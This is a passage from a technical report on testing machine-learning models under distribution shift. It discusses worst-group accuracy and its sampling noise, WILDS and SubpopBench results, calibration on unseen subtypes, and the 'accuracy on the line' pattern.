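The formula also assumes that the examples are independent, but messages from the same person are not. With the spread found among the Amazon reviewers, 1,500 reviews from 20 people would give a margin of about 6 points for the average, compared with 2.3 for 1,500 reviews from 1,500 people. For a test of new users, the number of users matters more than the number of messages. The same applies to hospitals and countries, so a test with only three of either would have a wide margin.

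Taking the minimum over many groups adds a downward bias on top of the noise, because the group with the lowest score tends to have scored low partly by chance. With 20 groups of 100 examples each and a true accuracy of 80% in all of them, the worst group would score about 72% and the best about 87%, a 15-point gap due entirely to sampling noise.

Chance lowers worst-group scores on published benchmarks. For NICO++, Yang and colleagues set aside 50 test images for each of about 350 combinations of object and setting. A model with a true accuracy of 80% on every combination should score about 62% on its worst one. The standard model scored 35.0%, which is too low for chance to explain, but a difference of a few points between two training methods on this dataset is weak evidence that one is better.

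Lum and colleagues show that the same upward bias affects most measures of disparity, including the gap between the best and worst groups and the average distance from the mean. Computing an interval with the usual bootstrap doesn't fix the bias, because resampling the data adds a second round of sampling noise and the interval forms around a number that is already too high. Their own estimator subtracts both rounds of noise from the variance. On census income data, the usual measures indicated significant disparities between groups, but the corrected one did not. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) traces a simpler correction, which subtracts only one round of noise, to Cochran in 1954, and recommends reporting zero whenever the subtraction gives a negative variance.

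A corrected variance measures how unequal the groups are but doesn't identify which group performs worst. To find that group, a developer can pick the one with the lowest accuracy on one half of the test data, then measure its accuracy on the other half. This second accuracy is free of the selection effect, although with small samples the chosen group may not be the true worst one.

Another option is to use fewer, larger groups. For the toxic comment task, Koh and colleagues tripled the size of the test set and merged several identities, for example into one LGBTQ group, so that each of the eight identities had at least 500 toxic and 500 harmless comments. They dropped mentions of mental illness, which were too rare to measure. This makes the scores more reliable, but merging can hide poor performance on one of the combined identities, and dropping a group removes it from the results. Reporting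 the small group's score with its margin of error would be more honest.

Sometimes the group labels are guesses, such as ethnicity inferred from a name and address. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) simulated the resulting errors and found that, in most scenarios, sampling error was larger than the bias from guessing. For groups below 1% of the sample, collecting more examples is therefore likely to matter more than improving the labels.

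### Shifts that compound

Testing one shift at a time can miss the worst failures. The satellite land-use task shifts both region and year, and the standard model's accuracy depended on the combination:

| Region | Images from before 2013 | Images from 2016 onwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | 3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | 2.8 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | 5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | 10.8 |
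| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | 36.8 |

A test by region on the older images would have ranked Africa second best of the five regions. A test on later years that reported only the average would have shown a modest fall in accuracy, from 59.7% to 53.0%. Neither test would have revealed the poor performance on later images of Africa.

Later African images may be harder in themselves, but that would explain only part of the drop in accuracy. When Koh and colleagues mixed later images into the training set without making it larger, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%. A shortage of training images doesn't explain the pattern either, since Oceania also had few and still had the highest accuracy. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may have changed more over the period, and note that its mix of buildings is unusual, with many more single homes and fewer recreational facilities.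 They also looked for a sudden drop after a new satellite sensor came into use in 2014 and found a gradual decline instead.

Testing every combination of factors soon requires too many labels. Five regions and six months make 30 combinations, which would need 45,000 labels at 1,500 each. But a first pass needs much less precision. With 100 labels per combination, a total of 3,000 would be plenty to reveal a 37-point drop, and the developer could then collect more where the scores look low.

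### Worst-group accuracy against precision

A model can become less useful even as its worst-group accuracy improves. Yang and colleagues found that, among the models they trained, those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision for any class.

The reason is easiest to see with a rare disease. Of 1,000 patients, 50 are ill, and the groups are simply the ill and the healthy:

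| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 20 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Precision for illness | 60% | 32% |
| Average accuracy | 96% | 90% |

An extra 75 false alarms among 950 healthy people barely affect worst-group accuracy, but for a doctor who has to follow up every alarm, two in three are now false. Model B may still be better if a missed case is much worse than a wasted appointment, but worst-group accuracy can't show whether it is. Precision also depends on how common the disease is, so the developer should calculate it at the frequency expected in use, not on a test set with equal numbers of ill and healthy people.

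Yang and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between worst-group accuracy and calibration error, but this reading is doubtful. They report a negative correlation, and lower calibration error is better, so taken at face value the result means that models with better worst-group accuracy were also better calibrated.

### Confidence on unseen subtypes

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

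$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. Calibration matters wherever confidence decides which answers a person must review, as in the fabric factory.

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, tested whether image classifiers stay calibrated on new subtypes of a familiar category, as when a wildlife classifier must label a species it has never seen as a bird. They trained the classifiers on broad categories using some subtypes of each, then tested them on other subtypes. Their largest dataset had 25 categories, with 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 held out. They used five datasets and five model designs, and did not use any held-out subtypes to train the models or choose settings.

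For one common design, ResNet-50, the results on the four main datasets were:

| Dataset | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Confidence, seen → unseen | ECE, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| Living things, 17 categories | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| Objects, 26 categories | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| iNaturalist species, 25 orders | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 10.3 → 19.3 |

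Across all models, accuracy fell by 7 to 40 points, while confidence fell by only 2 to 16. Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a confidence cut-off for accepting answers would let more errors through.

Poor calibration under shift was already well known, but researchers had mostly studied it with blurred or noisy images. To compare the two kinds of shift, Su and colleagues corrupted the familiar images just enough to cause the same loss of accuracy as unseen subtypes did. Confidence fell by 17.3 points on average on the corrupted images, compared with 9.9 on the unseen subtypes. A calibration test built from artificial corruptions would therefore underestimate how overconfident a model is on ordinary, sharp photographs of unfamiliar subtypes.

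The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. Fitted on seen subtypes, it reduced ECE on the ImageNet categories to 1.4 points for seen subtypes but only to 17.8 for unseen ones. A developer who checked the repair only on seen subtypes would have thought the problem was solved. A constant fitted on the unseen subtypes closed most of the gap, but using it requires knowing which inputs are from unseen subtypes. The model's confidence did little to identify them, since a threshold that flagged 5% of seen inputs caught at most 16% of unseen ones.

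More variety in training did help. With the number of images per category held constant, training on four subtypes instead of one cut the rise in ECE on unseen subtypes from 31 points to 23. ImageNet categories with many subtypes in training, such as dogs with 117, stayed well calibrated, while those with few were the most overconfident. The number of subtypes in each category is therefore an easy-to-get hint about where to test first, although it didn't reliably predict which individual category would fail.

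Su and colleagues ran their main experiments on image classifiers trained from scratch and did not test language models. Starting from a pretrained model reduced the rise in ECE on the ImageNet categories from 19.2 points to 12.8. The equivalent test for a support assistant would hold out whole kinds of question, for example about billing, and compare the assistant's confidence with its accuracy on those questions alone.

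## Choosing a public benchmark

A public benchmark can show whether a training method copes with a certain kind of shift, but not how accurate a model will be on somebody else's data. It is more useful to a developer when its shift resembles the one expected in deployment and its training data are about as varied as the developer's own. The camera-trap task in WILDS has training photographs from over 200 cameras, so a method can learn how cameras differ. A team with footage from two cameras shouldn't expect the same gain.

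Results can fail to carry over even between tasks in the same benchmark. Koh and colleagues tested CORAL, a method that pushes a model to represent all its training domains alike. CORAL raised the score on new camera traps from 31.0 to 32.8 but lowered the score on new families of molecules from 27.2 to 17.9.

This report has already mentioned WILDS and SubpopBench, the collection behind *Change is Hard*, several times. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets. BREEDS (2020) regroups the photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, so that the test set contains new subtypes of the training categories. Wild-Time (2022) has five datasets ordered by date, and TableShift (2023) has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks on tabular data. The language suites GLUE-X (2022) and BOSS (2023) take a model trained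 on one text dataset and test it on others for the same task.

| Suite | Data | Kind of shift | How the shift arises | Main score | Good use now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WILDS | Images, text, code, molecules | Domain, subpopulation and both together | Naturally, from new hospitals, users, years and so on | Depends on the task | Testing a method on realistic shifts |
| DomainBed | Images | Mostly domain shift | Altered digits, contrasting styles, different photo collections, camera sites | Average accuracy on a held-out domain | Comparing a new method with many older ones |
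| BREEDS | Images | Unseen subtypes | Regrouped ImageNet categories | Accuracy on unseen subtypes | Checking new varieties of a familiar object |
| SubpopBench | Images, text, X-rays, clinical notes | Subpopulation shift and unseen attributes | Both constructed and natural | Worst-group accuracy, with several others | Comparing methods for badly served groups |
| Wild-Time | Images, text, hospital records | Domain shift over time | Naturally, from later dates | Average and worst score over later periods | Judging the cost of not retraining |
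| TableShift | Tables | Mostly domain shift | Naturally, for example from new regions | Accuracy with and without the shift | Models that use customer or patient records |
| GLUE-X and BOSS | Text | Domain shift | Other existing datasets for the same task | Each task's usual score | Text classifiers that move to a new source |

Part of a performance drop on the two language suites can be concept shift, because datasets for the same task often come from teams with different labelling rules. Making a model more robust would not fix that part of the drop.

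### The WILDS gaps in 2021

These are the scores that Koh and colleagues obtained with standard training:

| Task | What differs in testing | Score | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in camera-trap photographs | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Tumour tissue in slides | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Genetic treatment of cells | Experimental batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
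| Biochemical properties of molecules | Molecular structures | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| Wheat heads in field photographs | Countries | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Toxicity of online comments | Identities mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 (average) | 56.0 |
| Land use in satellite images | Years and regions | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Wealth from satellite images | Countries | Correlation, lower of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 |
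| Star ratings of product reviews | Reviewers | 10th-percentile accuracy | 71.9 (average) | 53.8 |
| Code completion | Repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The rows can't be ranked by the size of the gap, because they use different scores and different comparisons. The wheat row compares models on the same test images, but the tumour row doesn't, so part of the tumour gap may come from a difference in difficulty. The tumour score also varied widely when Koh and colleagues repeated the training, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so a five-point gain in a single run is very weak evidence that a new method is better.

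WILDS 2.0 keeps the original labelled data and evaluation metrics but adds unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets, all except the cell images and the code. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. Unlabelled data is often available first in practice. For example, a new hospital can supply thousands of slides long before a pathologist has labelled any. The methods they tried for using such data had limited success. One of them, FixMatch, trains a model on its own confident predictions. On the camera-trap dataset, FixMatch scored 31.0 and standard training scored 32.2 in the benchmark's own runs, according to Wizwand, a site that aggregates published scores. Another team's re-run reversed the order, with 35.2 for FixMatch and 33.3 for standard training, so a difference of a couple of points can depend on who ran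 the code.

### How far the gaps have closed

Progress since 2021 has been uneven. The tumour gap has almost disappeared for the best methods. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, which covers results up to July 2024, lists a method based on a self-supervised vision transformer at 95.4% on the unseen hospital, higher than the 93.2% that standard training reached on familiar hospitals in 2021. Standard training with targeted augmentation, which varies the training images in the ways hospitals are known to differ, reached 92.1%. General-purpose methods on the same list reached only about 77%. Koh and colleagues had already pointed to evidence that staining is the main difference between hospitals, so most of the gain probably came from knowing what the shift was. A developer who doesn't know that about their own data can expect results closer to those of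 the general-purpose methods.

Standard training alone still generalizes poorly to new hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the original training procedure and got 96.6% on new images from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals.

On the camera traps, the best score for new cameras in Wizwand's list is 46.0, close to the 47.0 that the 2021 model reached on familiar cameras. About 10 of the 15 points gained since 2021 came from standard training of a much larger pretrained model, which scored 41.4, and the rest came from a better fine-tuning method. A larger model probably does better on familiar cameras too, so the gap between familiar and new cameras may have shrunk by much less than 15 points.

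Worst-group accuracy on comment toxicity has hardly improved since 2021, when group DRO, a method that gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss, raised it from 56.0% to 70.0%. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 72.1% for its best combination of model and method, which retrains only the model's last layer. That gain of 2.1 points in five years is about as large as the 2021 result's standard deviation of 2 points.

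Comparisons with results from 2021 are also getting harder to interpret. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) uses the tumour data with features from a model pretrained on other pathology images, so it doesn't present its results as a leaderboard entry. Models pretrained on much of the web may also have been trained on the test data. The benchmark is ageing as well. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the WILDS code had not changed since January 2024 as of April 2025. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* used a mirror of the tumour data because the official download server was unreachable. The mirror's split sizes matched the official ones exactly, a check worth repeating for anyone else who uses a mirror.

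### Online comments, product reviews and code

Three WILDS datasets come closest to products that people use directly. One of them, CivilComments, has about 448,000 comments on online articles, which annotators marked as toxic or non-toxic. Koh and colleagues keep all the comments on an article in the same split. They measure a model's accuracy separately on toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities, and report the lowest accuracy among these 16 overlapping groups. The smallest group, toxic comments that mention less common religions, has 520 test examples, so its accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

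Harmless comments mentioning Black people are often the worst group. Even after group DRO, Koh and colleagues' models got only 72.2% of them right, compared with 92.6% of harmless comments mentioning Christians. A model that *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) examined got 44.0% of the harmless comments mentioning Black people right, so the problem isn't confined to the original baseline.

The benchmark labels the identities a comment mentions, not those of its writer, so it can't show whether a filter works equally well for Black users. Most of the comments date from a single year, so it also can't show how a filter handles new slang. Its main score treats a missed insult and a wrongly removed comment as equally bad, so a moderation team that cares more about one of them needs to report the two error rates separately. Passing uncertain cases to human moderators won't necessarily help the worst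 group. Koh and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which letting a model abstain widened some disparities between groups.

The review dataset tests for consistent accuracy across people whose reviews were not in the training data, which many products need. Its main weakness is that it covers only prolific reviewers. Koh and colleagues required at least 150 reviews from each person to get reliable individual scores, but most customers of most products write far fewer. If prolific reviewers have more settled habits or write more informative text, the results will be too optimistic for everyone else, and there is no way to check this with the dataset.

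For code completion, the data are 150,000 Python files from 8,421 public repositories. The model takes up to 256 tokens of a file as input and predicts the next one. This task matched autocomplete fairly well in 2021, but current coding assistants write whole functions and edit several files at once. The split by repository is still worth copying, preferably with private code that can't have been in a pretrained model's training data. The score needs to be replaced with one that fits the product, such as the share of suggested changes that pass the project's tests.

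### The twelve SubpopBench datasets

Yang and colleagues chose datasets for SubpopBench that cover all four of their types of shift, here abbreviated as SC (spurious correlation), AI (attribute imbalance), CI (class imbalance) and AG (attribute generalisation):

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Smallest group | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | 4,795 | 1.2% | SC, AI, CI |
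| CelebA | Hair colour in celebrity photographs | 162,770 | 0.9% | SC, CI |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | 2,276 | 8.6% | SC |
| ImageNetBG | Objects on altered backgrounds | 183,006 | not defined | AG |
| NICO++ | Objects in various settings | 62,657 | 0% | AI, CI, AG |
| Living17 | Living things, with new subtypes | 39,780 | not defined | AG |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 206,175 | 0.7% | AI |
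| CivilComments | Toxicity of comments | 148,304 | 0.7% | AI, CI |
| MIMICNotes | Death of a patient, from clinical notes | 16,149 | 4.2% | CI |
| MIMIC-CXR | Any disease in a chest X-ray | 303,591 | 2.6% | AI |
| CheXpert | Any disease in a chest X-ray | 167,093 | 0.3% | AI, CI |
| CXRMultisite | Pneumonia in X-rays from two hospitals | 338,134 | 0.2% | SC, AI, CI |

Yang and colleagues now list 13 datasets on their website. Living17 comes from BREEDS.

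Yang and colleagues' version of CivilComments is much smaller than the one in WILDS, which has 269,038 training comments, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable. The two papers also classify the dataset differently. Koh and colleagues present it as a case of spurious correlation between identities and toxicity, while Yang and colleagues mark it as attribute and class imbalance. The WILDS results give some support to Yang and colleagues' classification. Balancing toxic and harmless comments in training, without using identity labels, raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2%, nearly as much as the best method that used them. The rarity of toxic comments therefore seems to explain most of the loss recovered so far, and balancing is worth trying in a moderation filter before collecting identity labels.

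### Constructed and natural shifts

Constructed shifts are useful because their makers know exactly what changed. Coloured MNIST, one of the DomainBed datasets, is the simplest example. The task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that reads every digit correctly will agree with the label 75% of the time. In the version that *Moment Alignment* (2025) uses, the digit's colour matches the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. A model that trains on the first two domains and looks only at colour will be right about 85% of the time in training, which beats reading the digit, but only about 10% of the time in the third domain. A score near 75% in the third domain therefore means that the model ignored colour, while a score near 10% means that it relied almost entirely on it. Natural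 datasets don't allow such a clear diagnosis, because nobody knows how accurate a perfect model would be on, for example, data from a new hospital.

The other DomainBed datasets range from artificial to natural. Rotated MNIST turns digits by fixed angles. PACS has 9,991 images in four styles (art, cartoons, photographs and sketches), and OfficeHome and DomainNet have similar contrasts. VLCS combines four collections of photographs. The most natural of the seven is Terra Incognita, with wild animals at four camera-trap sites, as *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes it. Few deployed models are trained on cartoons and then given sketches, and four sites give a method much less to learn from than the hundreds of cameras in WILDS. BREEDS is in between, since its photographs and subtypes are real but its makers chose which subtypes to leave out of training.

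There is fairly good evidence that robustness to one kind of shift need not carry over to the other. Koh and colleagues cite two large studies from 2020 in which robustness to corrupted images did not extend to photographs from other datasets. They also cite a study in which a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images. Most of the methods in *ODP Bench* (2025) for estimating a model's accuracy without labels worked well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. Su and colleagues' comparison of corrupted images with unseen subtypes showed a similar pattern.

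Text models show a similar pattern. *UNMASK* compared methods on CivilComments and on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to catch models that rely on shared words instead of meaning. The best method on HANS scored 64.7% or less in the worst group on CivilComments, well behind the best method there, which was no better than standard training on HANS. The two tasks differ in more than how their shifts arose, though, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the image studies.

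Gains on a constructed shift can carry over to a natural one when the constructed shift imitates it. Koh and colleagues mention a study in which adding artificial blur to training images improved accuracy on naturally blurry photographs. Targeted augmentation of tumour slides works on the same principle.

The choice of benchmark can change the advice on how to select a model. *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (2025) found that models with higher accuracy in familiar domains tended to do better in the new domain on PACS, but worse on the tumour slides. Choosing the model with the best ordinary test score, as the PACS result suggests, would therefore probably work badly for a new hospital. Similarly, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better results on DomainBed by selecting models on data from familiar domains, while Koh and colleagues did as well or better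 on WILDS by selecting on data from other unfamiliar ones. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the difference. When there are only a few very different domains, such as cartoons and photographs, performance on one unfamiliar domain is a poor guide to performance on another.

Another weakness of DomainBed scores is that information about the test domains can leak in through ImageNet pretraining and through choosing models by their accuracy on the test domain, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*.

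### Real shifts that did little harm

WILDS makes natural shifts seem to matter more than they do, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a large drop in performance. They acknowledge this and describe several real shifts that they left out.

Training on older Amazon reviews reduced accuracy only slightly. A model trained on reviews from 2000 to 2013 was 76.0% accurate on reviews from 2014 to 2018, and a model trained on the later years was at most 1.1 points better in any year. On Yelp, the largest such difference was about 3 points. The language that predicts a star rating evidently changes slowly.

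Koh and colleagues trained a model on reviews of books, films, home goods and electronics, then compared its accuracy on new product categories with that of models trained on each new category. It scored 75.2% on clothing, compared with 83.0% for the specialised model, and 76.8% on pet supplies, compared with 78.8%. Most other categories had smaller gaps or none. Some specialised models had much less training data, however, so the shift could reduce accuracy by more than these gaps. With the same number of reviews, training on four categories instead of books alone modestly raised accuracy on most new categories.

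In driving scenes, the effect of a shift depended on the task. When the model had to recognise whether objects such as bicycles and traffic lights were in an image, its accuracy was 87.1% on a mix of day and night images and 89.7% on images taken outside daylight hours. Accuracy fell by only 1 point from New York to California. But earlier studies had found worse results at night when a model had to outline objects or draw boxes around them. Tail lights are enough to show that a car is present, but not where its edges are. A team therefore can't conclude from a test of an easier task that its model is safe for night driving.

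The Yelp reviewers are a less convincing case of a harmless shift. Average accuracy on new reviewers was 71.5% and the 10th percentile was 56.0%, only a little below the 60.1% that chance alone would produce. But each reviewer had only 25 test reviews, so chance adds a lot of spread. Subtracting the variance due to chance, as with the Amazon reviewers, leaves a nontrivial gap of about 10 points between the average and the true 10th percentile, compared with about 17 for Amazon.

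These cases give developers a reason to measure the performance gap before trying to close it. A support tool that sorts messages by tone might run for years on old training data with little loss in performance. A team that assumed a gap as large as those in WILDS could spend months on robust training it didn't need.

### Matching an application to a benchmark

| Application | Where to start | What to add |
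|---|---|---|
| Comment moderation | CivilComments, then the toxicity task in BOSS for a new platform | Recent comments, and both error rates for each group |
| A text tool for many individual users | The Amazon reviews in WILDS | People who write little |
| A coding assistant | The WILDS split by repository | Private projects and a score for whole changes |
| Medical images at a new hospital | The WILDS tumour slides, or CXRMultisite if hospital and diagnosis are linked | More than one held-out hospital |
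| Customer or patient records | TableShift or WhyShift | A check for changed relations between inputs and outcomes |
| Cameras or sensors at new sites | The WILDS camera traps | The number of sites that the team really has |
| A model that will run for a long time without retraining | Wild-Time | Later months of the product's own data |
| New varieties of a familiar object | BREEDS | Calibration on the unseen varieties |

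No suite in this table is a good match for a chat assistant. They all score a model on one fixed input at a time. None tests a conversation of several turns or tracks how users' requests change as they learn what the assistant can do. LENS uses real requests from different groups of people, but only the first message and reply of each conversation.

Recorded conversations can't simply fill this gap, because a user's second message responds to the first reply and may make no sense after a different one. If the old assistant asked how long a headache had lasted and the user typed "since Tuesday", that answer wouldn't fit if a new assistant had asked about something else. A language model could play the user instead, but in Bean and colleagues' medical study, simulated patients succeeded and failed on different scenarios than real people did. For now, a team that needs to know how its assistant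 handles whole conversations with new users has to recruit some and observe their conversations.

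## Deciding whether a better pretrained model is enough

Before adopting a special training method, a team should find out whether a stronger general model would solve most of the problem. Most of the gain on the WILDS camera traps since 2021 came from a larger pretrained model with standard training. But a better model can still do worse for some groups, and fine-tuning it can undo part of its advantage.

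### Accuracy on the line

The case for simply using a better model rests largely on a pattern that Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) documented in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained over 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy under a shift. For many shifts, the second rose roughly linearly with the first.

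The line is straightest on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The line is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

where the slope $a$ and intercept $b$ depend on the shift. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation between models that the line explains.

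| Training data | Test data under shift | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of objects | A newly collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A newly collected test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| WILDS satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| WILDS camera traps, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| WILDS camera traps, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

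Changing a model's size, settings or training time moved it along the line but not off it, and so did training on random subsets of CIFAR-10 containing 1% to 80% of the data.

A team can draw a line for its own shift from a handful of candidate models and a labelled sample from the new domain. Suppose the slope is 1 and the intercept is −0.6:

| Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Gap in points |
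|---|---|---|
| 80% | 59.5% | 20.5 |
| 90% | 75.2% | 14.8 |
| 95% | 85.2% | 9.8 |
| 98% | 92.7% | 5.3 |

The gap shrinks by three quarters even though all four models are on the same line, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that a model handles the shift in a new way. The team can also use the line to estimate that a model would need about 97% ordinary accuracy to reach 90% under shift. If the best candidate's ordinary accuracy is 96%, a slightly better model may be enough, but if it is 85%, the team probably needs to do something else.

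### Why there is a line, and when it breaks

Miller and colleagues give a simple model that produces such lines. Two classes form round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier that separates them along a direction $\theta$ of length 1 has a probit accuracy of $\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma$. The shift then multiplies the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and pushes the centres by an amount $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. The new probit accuracy is

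$$\frac{\alpha\,\theta\cdot\mu + \beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma} = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

The first term is a straight line with the same slope, $\alpha/\gamma$, for every classifier. The second term moves classifiers off the line, but it is usually tiny because, in many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand. With 10,000 dimensions, the typical overlap is about 0.01.

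The argument fails if the shift isn't random with respect to what the models have learned. If $\Delta$ works against a feature that many of them rely on, the second term is large, and it hurts the models that rely on the feature most.

Some real shifts break the pattern. On the WILDS tumour slides, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy at the new hospital. Much of this spread remained after Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the relation between the two accuracies either. Accuracy at the training hospitals would therefore have given a new hospital almost no help in choosing between models.

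The correlation was also weak for CIFAR-10 images with added random noise, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, as the theory predicts. So even when two shifts both look like "noisy photographs", ordinary accuracy can be a good guide to performance under only one of them.

### Effective robustness

A model's height above the line is its effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020. If $L(\cdot)$ is the accuracy under shift that the line predicts, then

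$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}} - L(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})$$

In the example above, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy and 82% accuracy under shift has an effective robustness of $82 - 75.2 = 6.8$ points. Another model, with 95% and 84%, has an effective robustness of −1.2 points, but it is the better choice for users in the new domain because its accuracy there is higher. Effective robustness helps researchers tell whether a method does more than raise accuracy in general, but a team choosing a model should compare accuracy under the shift.

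In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP was far above the line on several variants of ImageNet. It had been trained to match images from the web with their captions, so it could classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no training on the task. CLIP did about as well on ImageNet's own test set as some standard models trained on ImageNet, and much better than those models on sketches and other unusual renderings of the same objects.

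CLIP's advantage varied by shift. Miller and colleagues found that two CLIP models were only slightly above the standard line on the CIFAR-10 shift. ImageNet models not trained on CIFAR-10 were further above it, which suggests that part of the usual drop in accuracy comes from learning the quirks of one training set.

ImageNet models fine-tuned on the task had higher accuracy than models trained from scratch, but on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images they fell on the same line as those models. On the camera traps they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints may help with new camera angles but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead. The content of the pretraining data may therefore matter as much as its size.

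### Do the benchmarks test for spurious correlations?

If models often relied on spurious correlations that fail under shift, models with better ordinary accuracy should sometimes do worse under shift. Some researchers have taken the rising line as evidence that such reliance is rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and prove that the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still had the line, so those datasets are probably poor tests of this reliance. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, says that for a shift to reveal the reliance, the spurious correlation must reverse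 or become much weaker relative to noise.

Coloured MNIST meets this condition, because the link between colour and label reverses in the third domain. A team that picked the model with higher ordinary accuracy would get the one that relies on colour, which does much worse in that domain.

A benchmark can be a bad test of spurious correlations and still represent a real shift well. The satellite images do come from later years, and better models classify them more accurately, which is good news for a team facing a similar shift. The objection is stronger against general claims. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. A team that suspects a spurious correlation should test on examples that break it, such as landbirds over water, because rising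 accuracy on other people's data is weak evidence about that risk.

### Failures that the average hides

The line can also hold for a test set as a whole but reverse for a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such parts:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar domains, and record which examples from the new domain each model gets right.
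2. Choose a subset size $S$, and search for the $S$ examples on which accuracy is most negatively correlated with ordinary accuracy.
3. Measure the correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

Trying every subset is impossible, so the search gives each example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\,s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

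The first term is the correlation across models, with both accuracies on the probit scale. The second keeps the total weight close to $S$.

The table gives the largest subset for each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

| Dataset | Examples in the new domain | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Comment toxicity (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
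| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

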